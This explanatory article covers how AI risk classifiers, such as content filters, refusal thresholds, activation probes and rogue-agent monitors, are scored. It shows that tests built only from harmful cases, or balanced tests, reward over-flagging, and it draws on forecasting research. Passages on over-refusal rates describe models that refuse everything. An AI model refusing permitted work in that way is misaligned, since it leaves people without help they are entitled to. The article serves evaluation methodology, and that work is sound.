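# Testing AI risk classifiers only on failure cases: why it rewards over-flagging, and how to weight rare dangers properly

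## What a risk classifier says and how its probabilities are scored

A risk classifier is any system that estimates the probability that a case is harmful, or simply labels it harmful or not. The case may be a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a step that an AI agent takes on someone's computer. AI companies use these classifiers to stop requests for help with weapons, fraud or break-ins, and to catch their own models misbehaving. The companies often test the classifiers only on cases already known to be dangerous, and report the share caught. This kind of test is a known problem in meteorology and economics. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that judging forecasts only after a catastrophe rewards forecasters who predict catastrophe every time. Whether a test of a risk classifier has the same fault depends on what the classifier outputs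 and how the tester scores that output.

### From a probability to an action

The most familiar risk classifier is the content filter, a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free filter for developers, shows the output for a frame of a war film. The filter returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes or no for each of thirteen categories of harm. It gives the frame 0.86 and a yes for violence, and 0.38 and a no for graphic violence.

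Google's *Safety settings* describes a filter that rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and lets the developer choose the level at which blocking starts. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the four levels are based on a number from 0 to 1. The rating measures probability, not severity, so in Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would find the second sentence worse.

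A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests has a classifier built into it. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, made that classifier explicit. In training, they put a special marker in front of every refusal and a different one in front of every ordinary answer. The trained model then assigns the refusal marker a probability before it writes anything else, and the operator chooses a threshold T above which the model refuses. Lowering T produces more correct refusals and more mistaken ones. For models without the marker, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gets a similar figure by adding up the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Both figures are probabilities of refusing, not of harm. Jain and colleagues, for example, also trained their model to refuse some unanswerable questions. They acknowledge that their probabilities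 may be inaccurate, so they test a range of thresholds.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that monitors Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash while people use it. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and scores each request for signs of a cyberattack. A score above a set threshold can trigger a countermeasure. They compare the probe with a language model prompted for a yes-or-no verdict, which has no threshold to adjust. To set the probe's threshold, they minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic get the largest weight because real attacks are very rare in it, and even a low rate of false alarms there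 would affect a great many people.

All three kinds of system therefore involve two separate judgements, even when the output is only a yes or no. The first is how probable harm is, which depends on the evidence. The second is how probable harm must be to justify a flag, which depends on how serious each kind of error is. Either judgement can lead to over-flagging, which means giving higher probabilities of harm or more flags than the evidence and the seriousness of the errors justify.

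### 100,000 messages and three classifiers

Suppose a chat service receives 100,000 messages in three bands. Classifiers can tell the bands apart, but within a band nothing distinguishes a harmful message from a harmless one. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Three classifiers, here named Calibrated, Alarmist and Complacent, give every message in a band the same probability of harm:

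| Band | Messages | Truly harmful | Calibrated | Alarmist | Complacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 98 (0.1%) | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Ambiguous | 1,800 | 180 (10%) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Plainly dangerous | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

There are 438 harmful messages, so the base rate, the share of all cases encountered in use that are harmful, is 0.438%. More than a fifth of the harmful messages are in the ordinary band, where a classifier with this evidence can find them only by flagging everything.

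A classifier has good *calibration* when its probabilities match how often the cases are harmful, so that one in ten of the cases it gives 10% is harmful. Calibrated is defined to have this property. Alarmist gives 0.85 to messages of which only 10% are harmful. Complacent's probabilities are correct in two bands and ten times too low in the ambiguous one.

"Calibrated" has a second use in AI safety that can cause confusion. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the word to describe the error rates a guardrail's threshold produces, and states that this is not probability calibration. A threshold can produce exactly the intended rate of false alarms even when the scores are meaningless as probabilities.

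*Discrimination* is the ability to give harmful cases higher probabilities than benign ones, regardless of the exact values. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case gets a higher value than a randomly drawn benign one, with ties counting half. All three classifiers have an AUC of 0.88 because they rank the bands in the same order. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that changing the probabilities while preserving their order does not affect the AUC, so the AUC cannot detect miscalibration.

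Kivlichan, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, announced that the scores of OpenAI's filter now more accurately represent the probability that content breaks the relevant policies, which is a claim about calibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the filter's performance as AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against hit rate, with values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC also depends only on how the filter ranks the cases in the test set, so it would be the same for Calibrated and Alarmist and cannot confirm the announcement.

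In practice, good calibration doesn't always come with good discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but were the worst of the four at telling flare days from quiet ones. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts were better at telling them apart but had the poorest calibration.

### What a threshold does to the three

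Suppose the service now flags every message with a probability of 0.05 or above. This threshold is right if the probabilities are calibrated and the operator considers a miss nineteen times as bad as a false alarm.

| At 0.05 or above | Flagged | Harmful ones caught | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 2,000 | 340 | 77.6% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Alarmist | 100,000 | 438 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
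| Complacent | 200 | 160 | 36.5% | 0.04% | 80% |

The *hit rate* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall or the true positive rate. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of benign cases that the classifier flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The denominators are easy to mix up. For example, Calibrated raises 1,660 false alarms, which is 1.7% of the benign messages and 83% of the flagged ones.

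Alarmist catches the 98 harmful messages that Calibrated misses, but raises 97,902 more false alarms, or 999 for each extra catch. A service that blocked everything Alarmist flags would be switched off. The difference comes only from the probabilities Alarmist assigns, since at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag the same 2,000 messages that Calibrated flags at 0.05. Someone with labelled traffic to test on can discover this and move the threshold, but someone who takes the probabilities at face value and calculates the threshold from the relative harm of misses and false alarms cannot.

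Precision also depends on the base rate, which can't be determined from the hit rate and false alarm rate alone. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that detect rogue AI agents, has a test set in which 8.1% of cases are rogue. A monitor built on a language model had a hit rate of 95.4% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%, and about 60% of its alerts were correct. A pattern-matching monitor had a hit rate of 86%, but its false alarm rate of 78% reduced its precision to 9%. If the language-model monitor kept the same hit and false alarm rates in traffic with the base rate of the 100,000 messages, its precision would fall from about 60% to about 7%. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, therefore ask evaluators to state the base rate they assume in use whenever they report precision.

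### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Hit rates and false alarm rates describe a classifier at one threshold. Judging its probabilities directly requires a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a penalty. If q is the stated probability of harm, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between q and the outcome, with 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, averaged over all cases. A harmful message with q = 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04, and a benign one with the same q gets 0.64. The *log score* gives a penalty of −ln q for a harmful case and −ln(1 − q) for a benign one. Lower is better for both. Some papers, including *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), reverse the sign, so it helps to check whether higher or lower is better in a published score.

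A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest weather forecaster could not exploit. They credit John McCarthy with first stating the idea clearly, in 1956.

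For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true probability that a case is harmful. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q², so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, and the square is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, so only q = p minimizes the expected penalty. For the log score, the slope of the expected penalty is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at p. Both arguments require both outcomes, because the penalty for a high q comes from the benign cases, and a test that leaves them out removes that penalty.

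Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test, including the absolute difference between q and the outcome. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. When harm is less likely than not, this is lowest at q = 0, so a classifier gets its best expected score by assigning the ambiguous band a probability of zero. On the 100,000 messages, the absolute difference averages 0.0058 for Calibrated and 0.0045 for Complacent, so Complacent scores better even though it understates a real danger tenfold.

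The proper scores over all messages are these:

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.00292 | 0.0146 |
| Alarmist | 0.01547 | 0.0860 |
| Complacent | 0.00306 | 0.0172 |

Calibrated does best on both scores, as it must. By the formula above, the other classifiers' Brier scores exceed Calibrated's by the average of (q − p)², the squared gap between the probability they state and the true one. About four fifths of Alarmist's excess comes from the 1,800 ambiguous messages, and most of the rest comes from the 98,000 ordinary ones, where the gap is small but the messages are many. A constant classifier that ignores the message and always gives the base rate, 0.00438, has a Brier score of 0.00436. Alarmist's score is more than three times as bad, even though it ranks the messages well.

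Complacent loses by much less, which is worrying for rare dangers. It gives 1% to a band in which 180 people have harmful intent, yet its Brier score is only 5% worse than Calibrated's. Its log score is 18% worse. The two rules differ most near zero. When a harmful message's q falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. At q = 0 the log penalty is infinite. The Korean solar flare forecasts beat Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score but have an infinite log score, because the agency at least once gave zero probability to an event that then occurred. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat such an error as "an unforgivable sin", but that treatment may be appropriate for a filter against weapons requests. Requiring a proper score doesn't settle the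 choice, since proper scores can weight cost ratios differently.

Machine-learning researchers often train models on the log score, but they seldom use it or the Brier score for evaluation. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half the papers that evaluated a yes-or-no classifier reported accuracy, the share of correct decisions, while Brier scores and log scores were rare. Accuracy suits rare dangers poorly because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. On the 100,000 messages, a filter that never flags anything is 99.6% accurate, while Calibrated, with a flagging threshold of 0.05, is only 98.2% accurate even though it catches 340 of the 438 harmful messages.

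## What a test set rewards once benign cases are removed or thinned out

Proper scores reward true probabilities only if benign cases count as well as harmful ones, and many safety tests include too few benign cases or none. Some contain only harmful cases, because those are the ones the testers worry about. Others contain equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, which makes harm over a hundred times more common in the test than it is among the 100,000 messages.

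### Scoring only the harmful messages

If every case in the test set is harmful, the Brier penalty is always (1 − q)² and the log penalty is always −ln q, where q is the classifier's stated probability of harm. Both shrink as q rises and reach zero at q = 1. Other proper scores have the same problem, because a proper score must give its lowest penalty at q = 1 when harm is certain, and in this test set it always is. A program that ignores its input and always outputs 1 therefore gets the best possible score.

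The table gives Brier scores on three test sets: all 100,000 messages, the 438 harmful ones, and a balanced set of those 438 plus 438 benign messages drawn at random. The last two rows are for programs that ignore the message.

| | All messages | Harmful only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.00292 | 0.571 | 0.286 |
| Alarmist | 0.01547 | 0.211 | 0.113 |
| Complacent | 0.00306 | 0.641 | 0.320 |
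| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 1 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the harmful messages alone, Alarmist and the program that always outputs 0.5 both easily beat Calibrated. The log score ranks the three classifiers in the same order, with 0.74 for Alarmist, 2.57 for Calibrated and 3.52 for Complacent. Complacent comes last, so the test detects understated danger, but it cannot detect overstated danger.

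Calibrated's probabilities are exactly right, although the average it gives the 438 harmful messages, 0.33, can look far too low. Nobody could tell 98 of those messages from ordinary ones, so a classifier with correct probabilities must give them a low probability.

Researchers have made this mistake with real data. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) reported in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* that trained classifiers systematically underestimate the probability of the rare class for cases that belong to it. In a 2014 follow-up, they computed a separate Brier score for the rare class. Discarding common cases from the training data lowered that score, and they concluded that the estimates had improved. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) objected in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that the lower score shows only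 that the probabilities for rare-class cases moved closer to 1.

### The odds formula

A balanced test set penalises high probabilities for benign cases, so always giving 1 is no longer the best strategy. But the penalty is still much too weak, and a short derivation shows by how much.

In outcome weighting, a tester multiplies the penalty on every harmful case by a weight w₁ and the penalty on every benign case by a weight w₀, so the weight depends on how the case turned out. Dropping benign cases at random affects which classifier wins in the same way as lowering w₀. Keeping one benign case in ten, for example, has the same effect as giving benign cases a weight of 0.1. Dropping all of them effectively gives them a weight of zero, and Lerch and colleagues point out that forecasters rank the same whether the tester deletes the cases or scores them as zero.

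Write S(q, 1) for the penalty when the case is harmful and S(q, 0) for the penalty when it is benign. If the true probability of harm is p, the expected weighted penalty is

w₁ p S(q, 1) + w₀ (1 − p) S(q, 0).

Dividing by w₁p + w₀(1 − p), which does not depend on q, turns this into

r S(q, 1) + (1 − r) S(q, 0), where r = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

This is the ordinary expected penalty for a case whose probability of harm is r. Since S is proper, giving q = r minimises it. The relation between r and p is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

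r / (1 − r) = (w₁ / w₀) × p / (1 − p).

The classifier that scores best on the weighted test therefore reports odds equal to the true odds times w₁/w₀. The true probability is the best answer only when the weights are equal. If w₀ = 0, the multiplier is infinite and the best answer is 1 for any case with any chance of being harmful, as before.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, dealt with the more general problem of forecasting a quantity such as rainfall or inflation, where the forecast is a whole probability distribution. They were replacing an earlier weighted test that was not proper. As Lerch and colleagues restate their theorem, multiplying a proper score by any non-constant weight w(y) on the outcome y makes it improper. If the true density is g(y), the forecast with the best expected score is

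f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz,

the true density times the weight, rescaled so that it adds up to 1. When there are only two outcomes, harmful and benign, this is the odds formula.

### What a balanced test set rewards

The 100,000 messages contain 99,562 benign ones and 438 harmful ones, so making the two groups equal multiplies the odds of harm by 99,562/438, or about 227. The best probability to assign rises from 0.001 to 0.19 for an ordinary message, from 0.10 to 0.96 for an ambiguous one, and from 0.80 to 0.999 for a plainly dangerous one. Alarmist scores better than Calibrated because its probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.99 are closer to these new values.

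The best Brier score any classifier could get on the balanced set with the same evidence is 0.099. On the full traffic, the classifier that achieved this would score 0.050, about seventeen times Calibrated's score and more than three times Alarmist's. A developer who used the balanced set to choose among many versions of a filter would move towards this classifier. Calibrated does worse on the balanced set than the program that always outputs 0.5.

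Much milder thinning is enough to reverse the ranking. Alarmist overtakes Calibrated on the Brier score once harmful messages make up more than 3.8% of the test set, and on the log score once they make up more than 4.2%. Alarmist therefore scores better on both measures even when 95% of the test set is benign.

The scores also stop being comparable between test sets. Calibrated's Brier score is 98 times higher on the balanced set than on the full traffic, though the classifier is the same. In an example from Hoessly (2025), *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score rises by 0.07 when the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, while giving a probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01. A difference between two published scores may therefore reflect the shares of harmful cases in the two test sets more than the classifiers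 themselves.

Medical researchers have in effect tested the odds formula, because they often balance their training data. Training adjusts a model's probabilities to score best on the training data, so a model trained on balanced data should learn the inflated odds. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated patients with disease rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. They balanced the training data by discarding healthy patients, duplicating sick ones or creating synthetic sick ones, then tested the models on 100,000 patients at the original rate. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the logarithm of the stated odds to make the probabilities right on average. A negative value means the probabilities are too high. The odds formula predicts intercepts of −0.8, −2.2 and −4.6 for the three rates, and the medians were −0.7 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −4.5 or lower. Balancing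 did not improve discrimination.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Tipping the Balance*, using ten real datasets with more than 600,000 patients. In one dataset, 11.1% of patients with chest pain had coronary artery disease. The formula predicts an intercept of −2.08 at that rate, and a logistic regression trained on data with duplicated cases matched it to two decimal places. Duplicating the cases raised the model's Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201 but left its AUC at 0.76. More flexible models did not always follow the formula as closely. On data about undiagnosed diabetes, where the formula predicts −3.18, duplicating cases gave one model an intercept of −3.27 and another −1.36. The formula describes the best answer on the balanced data, which a particular training method may not reach.

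### When the benign cases are not a random sample

Using the single multiplier of 227 assumes that the mix of cases within each group, harmful and benign, stays the same even if the share of harmful cases changes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states this assumption explicitly. Test builders who pick their benign cases by hand usually break it.

Suppose the tester fills the benign half with 438 ordinary messages, perhaps because recipes and homework questions are easy to find. Every ambiguous message in the test is then harmful, so a classifier scores best by giving all of them a probability of 1. If the tester instead wants difficult cases and takes all 438 benign messages from the ambiguous band, the best probability for an ambiguous message is 0.29. But the only ordinary messages left are the 98 harmful ones, so the best probability for an ordinary message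 is 1. A test meant to catch over-flagging would then give a better score to a classifier that rates recipes as more dangerous than ambiguous questions about poisons.

When the thinning is random and the tester knows the base rate, the tester can correct for it by applying the weights to the forecast as well, before scoring it. *Weighted scoring rules*, in the documentation of the Python forecast-scoring library scoringrules, describes this correction, which Holzmann and Klar proposed in 2017. For the balanced set, the tester multiplies each classifier's stated odds by 227 and then computes the Brier score. Calibrated now scores 0.099, Complacent 0.114 and Alarmist 0.428, so Calibrated again has the best score. Reweighting the sampled cases to match the base rate also restores the correct ranking.

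Neither method works on a test set with no benign cases. The correction turns every stated probability above zero into 1, so all the classifiers tie with a perfect score. The general reason, according to scoringrules, is that the corrected score ignores the forecast probability that an outcome of interest will occur. In a test for harm, the classifier provides only that probability.

### Hit rates, refusal rates and attack success rates

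Most safety tests report a rate, such as a hit rate, instead of a Brier score or log score. A hit rate judges flags rather than probabilities, so it is not a scoring rule on its own. It becomes one once the operator fixes a threshold t and flags every case whose reported probability of harm, q, is at least t. The penalty is then 1 for a harmful case with q below t and 0 for every other case. If the true probability of harm is p, the expected penalty is p when q is below t and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.05, an ordinary message with a 0.001 probability of harm has an expected penalty of 0.001 if the classifier reports 0.001, and 0 if it reports 0.05. A hit rate with a fixed threshold is therefore an improper scoring rule.

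Elkan describes the same problem for the flags themselves, using a table of penalties for right and wrong labels. A sensible table penalizes a wrong label more than a right one. If flagging a benign case is penalized no more than letting it through, the best policy is to flag everything. A test that reports only a hit rate has such a table, since it gives false alarms no penalty. Alarmist's 100% hit rate at a threshold of 0.05 results from this policy.

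The refusal rate on harmful prompts works the same way, with a refusal in place of a flag. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the tested model produces harmful output, so lower is better, and a model that refuses everything scores zero. A model can also score low by giving harmless answers to harmful prompts, so *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a separate refusal rate to distinguish models that are "safe by refusal" from models that comply without doing harm.

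A second rate, measured on benign prompts, exposes a model that refuses everything. *RISA* (2026), which tests a method for correcting when language models refuse, reports an over-refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. A model that always refused would have a 0% attack success rate, the best possible, but a 100% over-refusal rate, the worst possible. The two rates don't determine how many mistaken refusals one prevented attack is worth, so readers who want a single ranking have to choose that number themselves.

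Accuracy on a balanced test set is the average of the hit rate and the share of benign cases that the classifier lets through. This averaging determines how many false alarms count as much as one miss, without anyone choosing the number. Here, one more miss among the 438 harmful messages lowers accuracy as much as 227 more false alarms in the full traffic. The classifier with the best expected accuracy on the balanced set therefore flags every message whose true probability of harm is above 0.44%, the base rate. The 5% threshold used so far implies that a miss counts as much as only nineteen false alarms. A weight of 227 may be about right for some dangers, but here it comes from how rare the harm is, not how bad it is.

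An operator may reasonably give misses more weight than false alarms, and may want a filter that raises many false alarms to prevent one attack. If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the operator can get that filter by lowering the threshold for flagging. Building the extra weight into the test of the probabilities is a mistake, because the test then rewards inaccurate probabilities.

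### Which cases a tester can leave out

Every test omits most real-world cases, and many ways of doing so are harmless. Whether the omissions do harm depends on how the tester selects the cases.

Selecting test cases by outcome causes the distortion described so far. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows how a forecaster could exploit it. In the paper's example, a weather agency has two systems, A and B, that forecast the expected rainfall for each hour, and it will keep B only if B does better than A on heavy rain. If the agency scores only the hours in which at least 20 mm fell, B's developers would get the best expected score by forecasting the rainfall to expect if at least 20 mm falls, however unlikely that is, even though this makes the forecast useless to the public.

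*Selecting by a feature known beforehand* is harmless if the classifier can see the feature too. For example, a tester might score only messages in one language, or only messages that mention explosives. True probabilities still score best within such a group. On the ambiguous band alone, the Brier scores are 0.090 for Calibrated, 0.098 for Complacent and 0.653 for Alarmist. The order is the same as on the full traffic, but Complacent's error is easier to see because its score is 9% worse than Calibrated's instead of 5%. A tester who cares about one kind of danger can therefore concentrate on it, as long as the benign cases stay in.

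Whether the classifier has access to the feature matters because the feature may carry information about harm. Suppose that new accounts send 180 of the 1,800 ambiguous messages, and that 90 of those 180 are harmful. If Calibrated is given only the text, it assigns each of them a 0.10 probability of harm, which looks much too low on a test restricted to new accounts. That would be a good reason to give the classifier the account's age, but it would not show that its probabilities are wrong for the traffic as a whole.

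Some features also include the outcome, the judgement that a case is harmful. Anyone can check in advance whether a message mentions nerve agents, but classing it as a "request for help with making nerve agents" already involves that judgement. So does using a list of prompts that red-teamers wrote to cause harm.

*Selecting by the stated probability* is harmless for checking calibration. Lerch and colleagues explain that good probabilities stay correct when the tester groups cases by forecast, but not when the tester groups them by outcome. Suppose the tester takes every message that the classifier rates at 0.5 or higher. Calibrated's 200 messages have a stated probability of 0.80, and 80% of them are harmful. Alarmist's 2,000 messages have an average stated probability of 0.86, but only 17% of them are harmful. Its exaggeration is obvious, and the tester had to label only 2% of the traffic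 to find it. Complacent passes this check because its error is in the messages it rates at 0.01. To check for understated danger, the tester must also sample messages with low stated probabilities.

Ranking competing systems on cases selected this way is riskier, because a system can influence which cases count. Taggart considers an agency that scores systems A and B only on hours for which at least one of them forecasts 20 mm of rain or more. B sees A's forecast first. When B's developers expect only moderate rain, they can still enter 20 mm if they think it will be closer to the truth than A's forecast. The hour then counts, and they expect B to score better on it. If A's forecast alone decides which hours count, B has no reason to be dishonest, but A's developers can prevent any comparison by capping their forecasts at 19.9 mm.

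*Selecting by one system's own errors* produces a test set that developers often call a hard set or a failure set. At a threshold of 0.05, Calibrated misses 98 harmful messages. On a test set of those 98, Calibrated catches none by construction, Complacent also catches none, and Alarmist catches all of them. Flipping a coin for each message would catch about 49, so it would seem to be a better filter than Calibrated. On the full traffic, coin flipping would flag about 50,000 messages, of which about 219 would be harmful.

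Including false alarms in the failure set does not help. Calibrated makes 1,758 errors at this threshold, counting both misses and false alarms. A classifier that reversed every one of Calibrated's decisions would get all 1,758 of those messages right and the other 98,242 wrong. Also, a model whose answers vary from run to run will get some of its own past failures right on a second attempt without being changed, and a tester could mistake this for an improvement.

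Figures in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) show the effect with real classifiers. The paper compares human labels on WildGuardTest, a set of language-model responses, with the verdicts of Jev, a safety judge that hands over the cases it is unsure of. Jev confidently passes 30 of the 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, misses almost the same share, 10.9%, when it hands over as large a share of cases as Jev does. Llama-Guard-3 misses only 15 of the 30 responses that Jev misses.

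On a failure set of those 30 responses, Jev would score 0 and Llama-Guard-3 would score 15, the same score expected from coin flips. On a set of Llama-Guard-3's roughly 29 misses, Llama-Guard-3 would score 0 and Jev about 14, so the winner depends on whose failures the tester collected. If the two systems made their errors independently, they would share only about 3 misses, so the overlap of 15 shows that some responses are hard for both. A failure set is useful for finding such shared weaknesses, but the proportion of it that a system gets right does not measure the system's quality.

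### When the distortion is small

Outcome selection does little damage if harmful and benign cases are almost perfectly separable, because the true probabilities are then all close to 0 or 1 and multiplying the odds changes them very little. With the multiplier of 227, a true probability of one in a million becomes 0.0002, and 0.99 becomes 0.99996.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated forecasts of a quantity that was partly predictable and partly random. They compared a perfect forecaster, who knew the predictable part, with an "extremist" who added a constant 2.5 to the perfect forecast, and scored both only on the highest 5% of outcomes. The extremist scored better when the random part was large, but scored worse when it was small because its forecasts overshot even these outcomes.

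This reassurance applies only in part to a test for harm, where the outcome is yes or no. The extremist could forecast too high a number for an extreme outcome, but no probability is too high for a message that is harmful. A program that always outputs 1 therefore gets a perfect score on a harmful-only test, even when the cases are perfectly separable. An honest classifier scores nearly as well on those cases, so the test no longer penalizes honest probabilities, but it still cannot detect over-flagging. A balanced test with separable cases can detect over-flagging without penalizing honest probabilities.

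Rarer harms require better separation. The best answer on the balanced set stays below 1% for an ordinary message only if the true probability of harm is below about one in 22,500, but in the 100,000 messages it is one in 1,000. The results for Jev and Llama-Guard-3 suggest that real classifiers are also far from meeting this condition, since each confidently passes about a tenth of the harmful responses. Raising the confidence requirement to 0.99 reduces Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but only because Jev then hands over most of the cases.

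## What happened when weather and economic forecasts were judged on extremes only

The public usually looks back at a forecast only after something has gone wrong. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines that praised economists for predicting the 2008 financial crisis and blamed weather services for missing storms. Their most serious example is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Judgements like these ignore the days without a disaster, when a warning would have been false. Simulations and real forecasting records show how much ignoring those days can change a ranking.

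### A biased forecaster in a simulation

Lerch and colleagues' simulated extremist always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. They reported detailed results for the case where two thirds of the variance is unpredictable. They drew 10,000 outcomes, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and also scored a forecaster who always predicts 0.

| | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, top 5% | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, top 5% |
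|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

On all cases, the extremist's average distance from the outcome is about four times the perfect forecaster's. But on the top 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64, the extremist scores better on both measures. These outcomes average about 2.06. Only a third of the variance is predictable, so the perfect forecasts for them average a third of 2.06, or 0.69, which is about 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts average 3.19, which is closer, at about 1.1 too high.

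The perfect forecaster's shortfall also grows with the outcome. It averages 1.3 when the outcome is 2, and 2 when the outcome is 3. Nobody could have forecast these events better, but someone who saw only the extreme cases might conclude that this forecaster gets worse as events become more extreme.

The perfect forecaster still scores worse than the extremist on extreme cases when forecasts state a full range of probabilities instead of a single number. Lerch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity. It adds up, over every possible value, the Brier score of the stated probability that the outcome will be no higher than that value. Lower scores are better. The perfect forecaster scored 0.46 to the extremist's 2.05 on all cases, but 0.96 to the extremist's 0.79 on the top 5%.

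### US growth in the worst quarters

Lerch and colleagues then tested real forecasting models on US economic growth from the start of 1985 to mid-2011. The simplest model predicts growth from the two previous quarters and keeps volatility constant. A more flexible version lets both volatility and the influence of past growth change over time. They scored the two models first on all quarters, then only on quarters with growth below about 0.1%, roughly the worst tenth.

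| | Simple, all quarters | Flexible, all quarters | Simple, worst tenth | Flexible, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, one quarter ahead | 0.330 | 0.292 | 0.654 | 0.659 |
| CRPS, a year ahead | 0.359 | 0.329 | 0.870 | 0.970 |
| Log score, one quarter ahead | 1.044 | 0.833 | 1.626 | 2.016 |
| Log score, a year ahead | 1.120 | 1.019 | 2.010 | 3.323 |

The flexible model scores better in every row when all quarters are counted, but worse in every row when only the worst quarters are. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the CRPS difference in the worst quarters is tiny, so the models are about equal on that measure. The reversal is much clearer in the log scores and in the year-ahead forecasts.

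The simple model probably gains from this kind of test because its forecast ranges are usually wider than its rival's, as it cannot detect calm periods. Wide ranges lower its score in the many ordinary quarters, but they give more probability to a slump, and a test on slumps counts only that benefit. The model gains this way even though nobody deliberately biased it towards extremes.

We cannot prove this explanation with real data, as we could in a simulation, because nobody knows the true probabilities. The worst tenth contains only about ten quarters, and the flexible model might be poor at forecasting slumps. But its results on another score are evidence against a special weakness in slumps. Lerch and colleagues used a proper score that emphasizes low growth but still counts every quarter, and the flexible model again beat the simple one, by 0.052 to 0.062 one quarter ahead and by 0.062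 to 0.068 a year ahead.

### Economists who called the extremes

Human forecasters show the same pattern. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting and found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. Forecasters who did well on the extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall, so an employer who ranked them on extremes would probably have chosen worse forecasters.

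The same caution applies to entrepreneurs. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), a Harvard Business Review interview, Denrell argued that people naturally seek advice from someone who had a big success with one idea, but that this was probably a single success among many failures.

*The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, NYU Stern's summary of the research, gives Fang's explanation for why extreme predictions are linked to poor forecasting. Extreme outcomes are very rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to whatever signal they have make such predictions more often, and are sometimes right.

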